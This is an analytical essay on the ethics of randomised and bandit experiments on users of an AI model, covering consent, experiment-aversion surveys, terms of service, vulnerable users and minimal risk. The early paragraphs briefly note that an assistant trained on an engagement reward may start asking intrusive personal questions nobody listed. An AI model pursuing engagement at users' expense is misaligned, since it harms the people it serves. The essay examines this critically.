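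In an A/B test, people choose what to compare, who takes part and when to stop. With a bandit, engineers choose the available moves and the reward, and the software determines the rest from one conversation to the next. Bird and colleagues observed that such systems resist some common mitigations. This could happen with the four-move assistant, because its odds may change between the day someone approves them and the day a tenant uses it.

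How much of this is new depends on the assistant's list of possible moves. When there are only four, an engineer can read them all and delete the personal question before anyone sees it, and the company is plainly responsible for whatever it leaves on the list. Bird and colleagues raised questions more than they offered evidence, and they wrote before people could chat with assistants that compose their own questions. Such an assistant makes the problem harder because, if training rewards it for keeping tenants in conversation, it may begin to ask about their marriages even though nobody listed that question. Composer's extra questions at Cursor arose in a similar way.

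The legal definition of research depends on design, so the company could then truthfully say it had designed no experiment on questions about marriage, even though thousands of its users had been in one.

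## Is consent needed if either version could have been given to everyone?

When a company changes its assistant for all users at once, it doesn't ask each of them to agree, and few people think it should. If the company gives the same change to a random half of users, many people call it an experiment and demand consent. Michelle Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, calls this reaction the "A/B illusion". She considers it a mistake to be more suspicious of a randomised comparison than of giving everyone one of the same versions untested.

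### Meyer's argument

Applied to the four-move assistant, the argument runs as follows:

1. The company may have the assistant answer every tenant at once, without asking for consent.
2. The company may instead have the assistant ask every tenant a question first, again without consent.
3. If the company chooses between these at random for each tenant, nobody gets anything worse than what it could have given to everyone.
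4. So the random choice needs no consent of its own.

Meyer also thinks the random choice is often the better one. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, a commentary on an article she wrote with Christopher Chabris, she discusses a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their own age were saving. The executive would find out whether the letter helped if she sent it to a random half of employees. She would never learn this if she sent it to everyone on a hunch, because savings can rise or fall for many reasons.

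At the success rates used earlier for the four moves, a company that picked one at random and used it in all its million daily conversations would lose, on average, 87,500 successes a day compared with answering at once. If it split the conversations evenly among the four moves, it would lose the same number on the first day, but by evening it would know which move was best and could switch to it. Without the test, it would have no such reason to change its choice. Engineers' hunches are presumably better than random choice, though in the CK-12 tutoring study many of the experts' aids worked no better than no help.

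Fear of criticism can lead organisations to give everyone an untested version. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes how Pearson Education randomised students at different schools to three versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, but critics condemned the test when the media reported it. A company that expected this criticism might have trusted its instincts and given everyone a worse version. Similarly, according to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, government agencies in Norway found it easier to launch programmes of uncertain effect on a large scale than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them.

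Meyer limits her argument to low-risk tests of how a product or policy affects the people who use it, and only where asking for consent would spoil the results, not merely be inconvenient. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to "extract rent", meaning to profit at their customers' expense. Meyer replied that she had excluded such experiments. She opposes a consent requirement for the tests she does defend, but supports oversight through independent review beforehand and debriefing afterwards.

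### Could the company have asked everyone about their sleep?

The argument works only if each version would have been acceptable for everyone. If the assistant asked every tenant whether the letter should be formal, the question would be slightly tedious at worst. If it instead asked them all how the landlord was likely to reply, people in a hurry might be annoyed, but they could hardly say the company had wronged them.

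The question about sleep is harder to judge because its relevance depends on the dispute. If the tenant is complaining about noise at night, lost sleep is part of the complaint and belongs in the letter. If the dispute is about a deposit, the question is intrusive, even if every tenant gets it. Asking fewer tenants would affect fewer people, but it wouldn't make the question acceptable.

Meyer accepts this kind of limit. If Facebook were adjusting its feed to swing an election, she says, the right response would be to stop the practice, not to measure how well it works. The same limit would apply to an assistant that looked for frightened tenants so it could sell them upgrades.

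The dating site OkCupid's experiment is harder for Meyer to defend. The site told some pairs of users that they were well suited to each other when its algorithm had rated them incompatible. Meyer and Chabris considered the public's indignation misguided. But a site that told all its badly matched users they were well matched would be deceiving them about what they came for, so the experiment seems to fail Meyer's own test. Her best defence is that nobody knew whether the algorithm's predictions were any good, which was what OkCupid wanted to find out, but the site still reported a result that its algorithm had not produced.

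What the company knows also matters. Meyer and colleagues defend comparisons in which neither option is objectionable or seems clearly superior. The four-move experiment meets the second condition only until the first day's results come in. If the company leaves the 5% rule on after that, it is no longer choosing between two untested versions. Within 20 days of the start, the experiment will have lost 87,500 successes, as many as an even split would have lost on the first day.

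### Does the company use the tenant as a means?

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. A taxi passenger uses the driver without breaking this rule, because the driver has agreed to the arrangement. A tenant who gets a question because the company wants data has not agreed to be used that way.

Meyer applies Kant's phrase to experiments such as the Tuskegee study, whose subjects were unlikely ever to benefit from the knowledge gained. In the tests she defends, the company draws its subjects at random from the people who will use the improved product. When the researcher Mary Gray objected that experiments look different to people who have been "on the crap end" of them, Meyer answered that an untested rollout should worry us just as much. A company already exercises power over its users when it decides what they get. In her view, a company would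 exploit its users more by ignoring signs that a product harms them than by running a low-risk test to find out whether it does.

This is a good answer when nobody knows which response is best. It is much less convincing once the company has a clear ranking, because a tenant who needs help with only one letter may get a response the company expects to be worse and get nothing in return. The company could have asked for the tenant's consent, even though the sacrifice isn't grave.

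### Can a hidden experiment wrong someone it doesn't harm?

Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend, even if the friend never finds out and no harm results. A tenant might likewise feel wronged by a harmless experiment, because the company decided on the tenant's behalf that taking part was fine.

Meyer replies that users of an untested product are no better informed, because people can't give informed consent to effects that nobody knows. That is true, but users can at least see a change that is rolled out to everyone. If the assistant starts asking all tenants about their sleep, they can discuss it and complain, and a journalist can write about it. A question that appears in 1.25% of conversations looks like a response to something the tenant said, so tenants have no way of noticing the policy and can't object to it.

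Meyer allows an experiment without consent only when asking for consent would spoil the results, and this condition also limits what the company can keep secret. To compare the questions fairly, the company may have to hide which ones it chose at random, but it doesn't obviously have to hide that it varies its questions in order to learn. Telling tenants this might make some of them more guarded, and the company could test whether it does. Without such evidence, Meyer's argument gives the company no reason to hide that it is running an experiment.

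### Do users expect the assistant's best answer?

A tenant who asks for help probably assumes that the assistant will give the response that seems most likely to help. An untested rollout fits that assumption, because a product manager who acts on a hunch is still trying to pick the best version. Under an exploration policy, the assistant sometimes chooses a response to learn how well it works, rather than because it seems most likely to help.

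One reply is that people overestimate what anyone knows. In their surveys, Meyer and colleagues found that some participants believed experts already knew, or should know, which option worked. They call this a "proxy illusion of knowledge" because people attribute the knowledge to somebody else. If the company doesn't know which question helps most, it can choose one at random without knowingly withholding a better one from any user.

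Another reply is that a company may betray users' trust by giving them a particular version, whether or not it assigns versions at random. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2018) registered a plan for a survey in which Amazon considers recommending either its most highly rated items or its most profitable ones. A customer who takes the recommendations as a guide to quality can fairly complain about being shown the most profitable items, even if every customer gets the same list.

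Neither reply covers an exploration policy when one option is clearly ahead. The four-move software estimates which move works best but chooses a different one in 3.75% of conversations. The tenant may be wrong to assume that the company knows what works, but may still reasonably expect it to use what it does know. This problem is more serious for an assistant than for most web pages, because people ask an assistant for advice that they often can't judge themselves. The company could largely solve it by telling users that some responses are experimental.

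### What do people think of such experiments?

Meyer and colleagues tested for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each person read about a single decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Participants gave an average of 3.93 to printing the precautions on all the doctors' badges and 4.35 to putting up posters in all the treatment rooms. They gave only 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other. Healthcare providers responded much as the public did.

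The researchers also asked people for their reasons and analysed the answers in four of the experiments. None of the descriptions mentioned consent, but 18% of the people who read about a random test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy. About 24% of those who read about a random test objected to experimenting on people or "playing with lives". Only one of the 791 people who read about a universal policy made a similar complaint.

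Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached a different conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2020). Across six studies of corporate experiments, participants accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself. In *Why do people hate corporate experiments*, an interview with his business school, Esade, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People accept a test of a €5 reward for going but reject a test of a fine for staying away, because they dislike the fine.

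Part of the disagreement is about how to count objections. In one of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios, about retirement plans, 19% of participants objected to each policy and 37% objected to the random test. If the people who dislike one policy are not the same people who dislike the other, about 38% have a reason to dislike a test that includes both, even if nobody dislikes experiments. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios to account for this. Because each participant had rated only one option, the researchers paired ratings from different people, using new data to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. The average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less popular policy in each pair, so the aversion disappeared.

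They thought the descriptions explained the results in the other two scenarios. A hospital director who tests badges against posters knows about two measures that could save lives and withholds one from each patient. Participants who read only about posters had no reason to think of badges. In the other scenario, a doctor who randomly assigns blood pressure drugs reveals that he is unsure which is better, and he may be running an unauthorised trial.

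In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues answered the statistical criticism by having each of 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In every scenario except the one about autonomous vehicles, four of the five, the average rating for the experiment was lower than the average for each person's less preferred policy. The experiment was rated below both policies by 37% of participants, and 24% called it inappropriate without calling either policy inappropriate. These people weren't simply objecting to a bad policy inside the experiment. But opinion was divided, with 44% ranking the experiment worst of the three options and 37% ranking it best.

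Later studies suggest that aversion to experiments depends heavily on wording and setting. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who found aversion when they copied an original study exactly but no general aversion when they changed the wording, the response options and the participants. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the team had changed too many things at once to tell which one mattered. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives. Aversion was lowest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where participants had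 little reason to think that experts already knew the answer.

The findings are compatible if people differ. Many object only to the policies, a substantial minority objects to the experiment itself, and others prefer to experiment. The average response then depends on who takes part, what the experiment involves and how much its description reveals about the experimenter's doubts.

People's answers also depend on whether they are judging a test or choosing whether to run one. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about two ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. A random test was the most morally appropriate option for 39%, but 61% said they would choose it if they were in charge. When the researchers told another 500 people that their choice might determine what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the test.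 So did 67% of 75 policy experts. However, these participants were deciding for other people, and the households might have answered differently. Some participants also stood to earn money by predicting the results later.

None of this settles whether the company needs consent. Even if nine tenants in ten don't mind the question about sleep, the tenth still hasn't agreed to it. Nor is a random choice between two equally good ways of drafting a letter wrong just because most people dislike it. Vogt and colleagues also mention separate work in which many people objected even when told that the experimenters would obtain consent, so a consent form wouldn't satisfy everyone.

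The surveys are more useful for checking whether each version is acceptable for everyone. Simonsohn advises companies to test only policies that people would accept outside an experiment, and to survey users if they are unsure. The company could ask a sample of tenants how they would feel if the assistant always asked about their sleep. This would be an inexpensive way to check whether tenants find that version acceptable, as Meyer's argument requires.

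### What happens to people who live with constant experiments?

Survey participants judge one imagined experiment at a time, but freelancers on online platforms may go through many real ones, and their income depends on the results. *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* (Weiss, 2024) describes research on such platforms by Rahman and colleagues (2023). The platforms tested different ways of scoring people's work, displaying their skills and letting them communicate with clients, and these changes affected workers' ratings and how much work they got.

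Twenty years ago, workers could opt in or out of such tests. Now the platforms run them covertly, and workers waive their rights when they open an account. Those who noticed the frequent changes began to see themselves as laboratory rats instead of valued users. They couldn't complain to the platform or opt out, because chatbots blocked their messages. Some grew frustrated and then apathetic, and their income and well-being declined.

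A defender of Meyer could fairly say that the same changes might have hurt these workers just as much if the platforms had imposed them on everyone. The workers' accounts don't separate the effects of secrecy or randomisation from those of an unstable rating system. But the case reveals a weakness in the claim that a random split leaves nobody worse off than a universal policy would. Suppose a platform lowers every freelancer's score by a fifth of a point. Their ranking stays the same, so nobody loses a job to a rival. If it lowers the scores of only a random half, those freelancers lose work to the others.

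Unlike tenants who write to different landlords, two people who ask the assistant for help applying for the same job are competing with each other. If one of them is randomly given a weaker response, that person could miss out on the job as a result.

Repeated experiments add a further burden because users have to keep adapting. Meyer compares one test with one rollout, and a person can adapt to either version if it stays the same. Freelancers didn't have that stability, and neither would someone who used the assistant all day at work without knowing whether it would answer or ask a question. An assistant that switches unpredictably is a different product from either version, so the company can't justify it merely by showing that each version would be acceptable on its own.

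### Which questions does the argument cover?

Meyer's argument easily covers the question about formality while the company doesn't know whether asking it helps. It also covers the question about the landlord's likely reply, which takes the tenant a little more time. In both cases, the company could have asked every user the question, the risk is low, and testing is better than guessing. The company may repeat the comparison when it has reason to think the ranking has changed, as long as it doesn't deceive users about experimenting.

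The personal question qualifies only in conversations where it is relevant and easy to decline, and only until the results show that it does worse. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* makes a similar distinction for tests of health messages. These tests usually carry minimal risk, but when the topic is sensitive or the methods may be deceptive, the paper suggests getting consent, or debriefing people afterwards if telling them in advance would confound the experiment.

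The argument doesn't cover a question that the company keeps asking out of habit despite knowing it is worse, or one that the algorithm selects because it sells upgrades. It also doesn't cover random differences between users who compete with each other. In some of these cases, the company should stop. If it has a good reason to keep giving some people a response it expects to be worse, it can't justify this by saying that it could have given everyone the same response, and it needs those people's consent.

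## What would count as informed consent to an experiment that keeps changing?

A company that needs its tenants' consent may think it already has it, because every tenant accepted the terms of service at sign-up.

### Do the terms of service count?

Consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness, and accepting the terms does badly on all three.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside most of Europe, allow the company to use people's conversations to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar permission and add that "Our Services are novel and will change", and that Anthropic may modify its services "at any time without notice to you". OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* both list research among the companies' reasons for using personal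 data.

A tenant who read all this would learn that the company studies conversations and changes its product. OpenAI's terms don't mention randomised tests, and Anthropic's examples of change include new features and different capacity limits. Neither company is known to run anything like the four-move experiment, but a company that did could hardly claim that wording like this explained it.

Both companies let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, with some exceptions at Anthropic. Opting out wouldn't necessarily stop an experiment, because Thompson sampling needs only a count of successes and failures, which a company could keep without training its language model on those conversations.

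People who volunteer for a study usually learn much more. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) asked participants to spend a quarter of an hour on games such as Connect Four. Its consent form gave the study's purpose, the tasks and their length in minutes, the data the researchers would collect and an address for questions. Participants ticked a box to agree before they started.

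Few users seem to know what they have accepted. For *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg surveyed 157 American adults, nearly all of whom had used a chatbot. Respondents averaged 6.7 correct answers out of 8 on a quiz about AI, but 48.4% said they weren't familiar with chatbots' privacy policies and only 8.9% said they were very familiar.

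Consent is voluntary only if a research subject can refuse without penalty. An OpenAI user who rejects a change to the terms "must stop using our Services", and Anthropic has the same rule. The tenant must therefore accept the experiment or give up the assistant, which is a hard choice for someone with a letter due tomorrow. This isn't coercion as the Belmont Report defines it, because nobody is threatening the user with harm.

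A study under the Common Rule couldn't use these terms as its consent form, even if every user had read them, because the rule forbids consent text in which subjects appear to waive their legal rights. As far as the law allows, both companies limit what a user can recover to $100 or the amount the user recently paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI's users also give up jury trials.

Some reviewers of platform research take a more generous view. *Predictive Response Optimization*, a Meta study of how to respond to suspected abuse, reports that its reviewers thought the terms of Instagram and Facebook gave users "a sufficient level of transparency". They had a better case than the four-move company would, because the terms specifically covered the use of data to investigate suspicious activity, and a fuller warning might have helped the people Meta was trying to stop. The four-move company has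 no such reason to withhold a fuller warning from a tenant who wants a letter. Transparency is also only part of consent, because a company can tell people exactly what it is doing and still give them no way to refuse.

### What changes after the tenant agrees?

Suppose the company writes a proper consent form that lists the four moves and the chance of each. The form may soon be wrong.

The selection probabilities change first. Under Thompson sampling, the personal question's chance of being chosen starts at 25% and would fall to almost zero by the end of the first day. The probabilities can also change sharply under the simpler 5% rule, because it strongly favours whichever move is leading. If the personal question took the lead, tenants who had agreed to an occasional question about their private lives would get one nearly every time, without the company changing the rule.

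Meta's system shows how much such odds can change. When the team added a warning message to the available actions on Instagram, the software at first selected it 13% of the time. A month later the rate had fallen to 4%, because the operators of some abusive accounts had learned to get round the warning. On Facebook, the selection rate of another new action fluctuated widely for about a month before it settled.

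Both of those actions were added to a running system, and engineers could add a fifth move to the tenant's assistant just as easily. They can also change the reward. Meta's team sensibly added the cost of text messages to what its Instagram system was minimising, and spending on those messages fell by 80%. But a tenant who had agreed to help find out which questions lead to better letters would not have agreed to an experiment in saving the company money.

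The hardest change to describe in advance is what the policy learns about the tenant. If people who write at three in the morning answer the sleep question at length, a contextual policy might learn to ask them more often. The software would then be singling these people out, though no engineer had labelled them insomniacs. Depending on the reward, it could also learn to leave them alone or to keep them talking. Meta's team excluded sensitive data from collection, which is a sound precaution, but the time of day doesn't look sensitive until a policy uses it to treat people differently.

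### What exactly can a tenant agree to?

The narrowest form of consent would cover a single move. Before asking about sleep, the assistant could ask whether the tenant minds a personal question. The tenant would know what was coming and could easily say no. But asking permission first changes the move, so the company would no longer be testing the original one. The tenant also wouldn't know that the question was part of an experiment.

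A tenant could instead agree to a set of moves. With only four, the tenant could read them all, and the agreement would still hold if the odds of each move changed. That is a weakness when one of the moves is unwelcome, because the tenant would have agreed to it however likely it became. This approach doesn't work at all for an assistant that composes its own questions, because there is no list to show.

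The most promising option is a rule with limits. The tenant agrees that the assistant may vary its responses in order to learn, and the company promises to stay within bounds that the tenant can understand without knowing any statistics. For the four-move experiment, they might be:

- The assistant chooses only among the four moves, and a personal question must concern the dispute.
- No tenant gets more than one personal question a week, even if that move takes the lead.
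- Success means that the tenant accepted the letter, and never that the tenant bought something.
- The policy doesn't use a tenant's history or habits to choose a question.
- The experiment ends after 30 days.

The odds can then change within the limits, but the company must ask users again before loosening any limit. Engineers can build each limit into the software, so keeping the promise doesn't depend on anyone remembering it. An assistant that writes its own questions would need limits on topics instead, which are less reliable because other software has to judge whether each question is on an allowed topic.

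Under these limits, the company can't use the personal question freely until the experiment ends, even if the question turns out to help most. The company could then offer it to everyone as an ordinary feature, which tenants could see and complain about.

### How should the company ask?

The company also has to choose how to ask, and the methods below can be combined.

| Method | Whom or what it protects | What it costs |
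|---|---|---|
| Opt-in test group | Everyone who hasn't chosen to join | Fewer conversations, from people who may be unusual |
| Setting to opt out | People who object and find the setting | Little, but many who stay in may never have seen it |
| Broad consent, given once | People who object to any experiment of the kind described | The agreement goes out of date as the experiment changes |
| Renewed consent when the moves change | People who accept the old moves but not the new one | Delays for engineers and interruptions for users |
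| Short notice in the conversation | The tenant's knowledge at the moment it matters | Space on the screen, and perhaps more guarded answers |

A large company could experiment only on users who opt in and still get enough data to compare moves overall. If only 1% of the million daily conversations came from volunteers, an even split would give each move 2,500 conversations a day. The margin of error on the difference between the two best moves would be about 2.7 percentage points, and the true gap is five points, so a day would usually be enough to rank them. Learning what works for each kind of request would take much longer. With 1,000 equally common kinds, finding the same gap within each of them would take about ten months.

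An opt-out setting keeps far more people in the experiment than an opt-in one, but the company can't treat everyone who stays in as having agreed. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) analysed four experiments at Twitter in which between 1% and 10% of users turned off a feature that was on by default. Some of the users who left it on liked it, others had probably never looked at their settings, and the company can't tell the two groups apart.

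Renewed consent is practical if the company doesn't ask too often. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked its existing users to choose whether it could use their data to improve its models. An engineer who adds a move every week couldn't reasonably send a request for each one, and tenants would soon accept them without reading them. Combining the new moves into one request every few months would slow the engineer down, but tenants might actually consider it before deciding.

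Alzughbi and colleagues showed each participant 12 descriptions of studies in which people talk to a chatbot, and asked whether they would take part. Participants were least willing when the researchers would never ask again before reusing the data. They were more willing when the researchers would tell them about new uses, let them opt out or ask them to opt in, with no significant difference among the three.

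But when the data would be used to make the model more accurate, participants felt safer with an opt-in for a study about medical advice and an opt-out for one about film recommendations. The studies were imaginary, and the choices were about reusing data, not random treatment. Still, the pattern suggests that a notice and an opt-out setting are enough for the tenant's assistant to test the question about formality, while the company should put personal questions only to people who have opted in.

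### What could a short notice say?

Here is a 60-word notice for the four-move experiment as it originally stood, with the 5% rule and no opt-in:

> We're experimenting with how this assistant responds. In about 1 in 20 conversations, it chooses at random among answering right away, asking for details, asking a question to make you think, and asking something personal. You can skip any question. We record how you react so we can improve the assistant. You can turn this off in Settings, and nothing else will change.

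It is already much more informative than the terms of service. It names the moves, admits to the random choice and offers a way out that doesn't cost the tenant the assistant. But it leaves out a good deal:

- Some of the responses may help the tenant less, and after the first day the company knows which.
- "Improve" could mean better letters, longer conversations or more sales.
- The leading move can change, so a personal question could become the usual response.
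- A personal question may be upsetting.
- The policy may use what it knows about the tenant to decide what to ask.
- The notice gives no end date, no contact and no account of who sees the answers or how long the company keeps them.

A link to a longer page could cover most of the omitted information. But the consent request itself should include the eight-word sentence "Some of these responses may help you less," because that fact is the most likely to change a tenant's mind. A company that is too embarrassed to print the sentence should probably reconsider the experiment.

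The notice has no box to tick, so a tenant who keeps typing may have agreed or may have ignored it. That uncertainty is acceptable for a question about formality. For personal questions, the company should replace the notice's last sentence with a choice set to "no" by default.

### Does asking for consent bias the results?

Companies often object that asking users for consent would ruin the experiment by changing who takes part and how they behave. Meta's researchers relied on this objection but acknowledged that it had "never been tested rigorously" in studies like theirs.

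In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Some participants learned that their decisions would train an AI, and some of those could choose whether to allow it and whether to read how the training would work. Most allowed it, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

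So the objection is partly right, since informed people did behave differently. The same researchers had already found in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) that people change their behaviour to teach an AI habits they want it to have. But readers in the later study had chosen to read, so they may have cared more about fairness to begin with. A tenant in a hurry also has less reason to teach the software than someone whose whole task is to judge what is fair.

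If only people who read a notice change their behaviour, a company that finds its notice had no effect can't conclude that the notice is harmless, because perhaps nobody read it. Changing the notice's length may not help much. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues found that detailed and brief explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

Instead of randomising, the company could try letting users choose a setting and comparing the groups. Milli and colleagues tested this idea on Twitter with millions of users. Twitter had run randomised experiments on four features, including personalised notifications and the algorithmic timeline. Milli and colleagues tried to reproduce each result by comparing users who had kept the feature with users who had turned it off.

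In three of the four cases, the comparison got the direction of the effect wrong. People who turned off personalised notifications spent more time on Twitter than people who kept them, which suggested that the notifications reduced use, but the randomised experiment showed that they increased it. In the fourth case, a filter for low-quality notifications, the direction was right but the estimates were 2.5 to 5 times too large. Adjusting for up to twelve characteristics, such as account age and number of followers, didn't fix the errors in any of the four cases.

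The researchers suspect a deeper problem, which they call a "Catch-22". Platforms give people choices partly because nobody fully understands what each person wants, but correcting for those choices requires that understanding.

This is a strong argument for random assignment and a weak one against consent. Twitter's randomised experiments themselves let people in the treatment group turn the feature off, and statisticians have a standard correction for that:

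effect on those who kept the feature = difference between the two whole groups ÷ share who kept it

Suppose the assistant asks one group of tenants a personal question by default, and 5% of them turn such questions off and get an immediate answer instead. The group's success rate is 19 percentage points lower than that of tenants who always get an immediate answer. If being placed in the group made no difference to those who turned the questions off, we can divide 19 by 0.95 to find the effect on tenants who got the question, a drop of 20 points. We still wouldn't know how those who turned the questions off would have reacted to them.

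Twitter's users could reject the feature but could not leave the experiment, because the control group went without the feature whatever its members preferred. Letting people leave the experiment completely adds another source of uncertainty, which grows with the number who leave. If 5% leave and the personal question succeeds with 40% of the rest, its success rate among all tenants must lie between 38% and 43%, however much the people who left differ from those who stayed. If only 1% join, the rate among all tenants could be almost anything.

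An opt-in experiment therefore gives a dependable ranking for volunteers and a guess about everyone else. The company can improve the guess by inviting a random sample of tenants and checking who accepts. For personal questions, it could also offer the result only to people like the volunteers.

### What about children and people in crisis?

Some users can't give valid consent, however good the notice is. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 and requires a parent's or guardian's permission for anyone under 18, while Anthropic requires its users to be adults. A parent who lets a daughter use an assistant for homework hasn't agreed to an experiment in which it asks her personal questions. US rules for research on children generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement.

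A company could ask both the parent and the teenager to agree. OpenAI already estimates users' ages and lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, so it could make the request through linked accounts. But linking is voluntary, and either side can end it. The safest default is to exclude anyone who may be under 18 from the experiment unless both parent and child have agreed, and to leave out personal questions even then. If teenagers are excluded, the company will know less about what helps them and may give them responses that it tested only on adults. That is a reason to run a separate study with proper permission rather than include them by default.

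Some adults may also be unable to understand a notice, for example because of dementia. A legally authorised representative could consent for them, but an assistant will rarely detect that a user needs one.

A crisis can leave a capable adult unable to make decisions for a few hours. Suppose a tenant opted in while calm and writes one night a month later that the eviction is tomorrow and there is no point in going on. The earlier agreement covered only help with letters. The tenant may now be unable to give new consent, and a consent screen would delay help. The assistant should stop exploring and give the response that the company has the best grounds to think is safe.

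Software won't recognise every such conversation at the start, and sometimes the experiment itself will reveal the crisis. A tenant who gets the randomly chosen question about sleep may reply that they hope not to wake up. From that message on, the company should stop choosing the assistant's moves at random, and it shouldn't count the tenant's long, unhappy reply as a success.

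## Is the risk minimal, and who bears it?

Most tenants who get the question about sleep will answer it, skip it or wonder why the assistant asked, but a few may be badly upset. The likelihood of that matters legally because an IRB can waive consent only when the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. A company without IRB oversight still has to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

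### The four moves

Answering at once adds no risk, since that is what the tenant asked for. Asking about formality takes a few seconds. Asking how the landlord is likely to reply takes longer and may worry a tenant who had avoided thinking about it, but friends and housing advisers ask such questions all the time.

Any of the three questions can also do harm by helping tenants less. At the success rates used earlier, the personal question fails 20 percentage points more often than an immediate answer. Most of the tenants affected lose a few minutes. But a tenant whose reply to an eviction notice is due at midnight could give up and miss the deadline, which is a serious harm, though presumably a rare one.

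The personal question is the hardest to classify. Researchers commonly regard interviews and surveys as minimal risk, according to *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, and some of those interviews are much more intimate than a question about sleep. The first worked example in *Understanding Minimal Risk*, from SACHRP, the federal advisory committee that considered the altered pedestrian signal, is an hour-long interview about end-of-life decisions with people recruited at a cancer centre. In another case, its *Guidance on assessing minimal risk* (2007) judged an interview with patients to be minimal risk because a trained interviewer would reduce any harm and the subjects' experience as patients would make the conversation less uncomfortable.

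The tenant has no trained interviewer to hear a change in their voice and, having come for a letter, hasn't prepared for a conversation about insomnia. But a single typed question is much easier to ignore than an hour-long interview.

The best experimental evidence on personal conversations with a chatbot comes from an IRB-approved trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, than people who could discuss anything. Both effects faded among people who used it for longer each day.

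That is mildly reassuring about the average user. But participants raised the topics themselves, from a list that included what they were most grateful for, so the chatbot didn't surprise them with a question. The trial was also far too small to detect rare harms. About 330 people discussed personal topics, and even if none had come to serious harm, the true rate of harm could have been nearly 1%.

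A single question about sleep therefore probably poses minimal risk to most tenants if it is relevant to the dispute and easy to skip. The risk may be more than minimal if the assistant asks the question every night for a month, or asks it of someone in crisis.

### Whose daily life?

The definition of minimal risk doesn't specify whose daily life is the baseline. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* points out that a seriously ill person's ordinary days may include invasive procedures. Under the relative standard, which uses the subjects' own lives as the baseline, researchers could do painful things to sick people and call the risk minimal. The uniform standard uses the life of an ordinary healthy person, whoever the subjects are.

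The relative standard gives perverse results for people in trouble. A tenant facing eviction already gets frightening letters and sleeps badly, so one more distressing question would hardly stand out. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* likewise objects that a daily-life standard would seem to let researchers expose children in war zones to risks similar to the enormous ones they already live with. The South African Medical Research Council avoids this problem by referring to the daily lives of people "in a stable society".

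SACHRP chose the uniform standard for research on children. Its recommendation, which HHS publishes, is to compare a study's risks with those encountered by "normal, average, healthy children living in safe environments". Some institutions extend this standard to adults. Diné College (2024), for example, tells its researchers to compare risks with those of an average, healthy person in a safe environment.

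Even with a uniform baseline, investigators have to estimate the harm to the tenants they will study, not to an average tenant, and compare that estimate with the baseline. A question that is trivial for most people may pose more than minimal risk to tenants who are about to lose their homes.

Either standard could become circular. If in a few years every popular assistant asks people about their sleep, their marriages and their fears, a company could argue that such questions are part of daily life, and that an experiment using them is therefore minimal risk by definition. The industry would then be setting the baseline for judging its own experiments, and each intrusive product it launched would make the next experiment look safer.

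The words "safe environment" help a little, because a common practice isn't necessarily a safe one. Asking why daily life should be the baseline gives a better answer. In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) considers this question for research that offers children no medical benefit. She rejects the risks of a routine check-up as the standard because a check-up is meant to benefit the child. She also rejects the risks of charity work, because babies don't do any. She defends the risks of daily life because they are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and the ability to live a meaningful life.

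People accept the dangers of walking to the shops or falling in love because of what they get in return. If that is why ordinary risks are acceptable, a risk isn't acceptable merely because it is widespread. A company that adds an intrusive question to a letter-writing service without telling anyone why hasn't offered users that kind of exchange. A sensible comparison for the tenant's assistant would be a human housing adviser, since that baseline doesn't shift when chatbots change. Such an adviser asks about sleep when it matters to the case and stops if the client looks upset.

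### A tiny risk, 12,500 times a day

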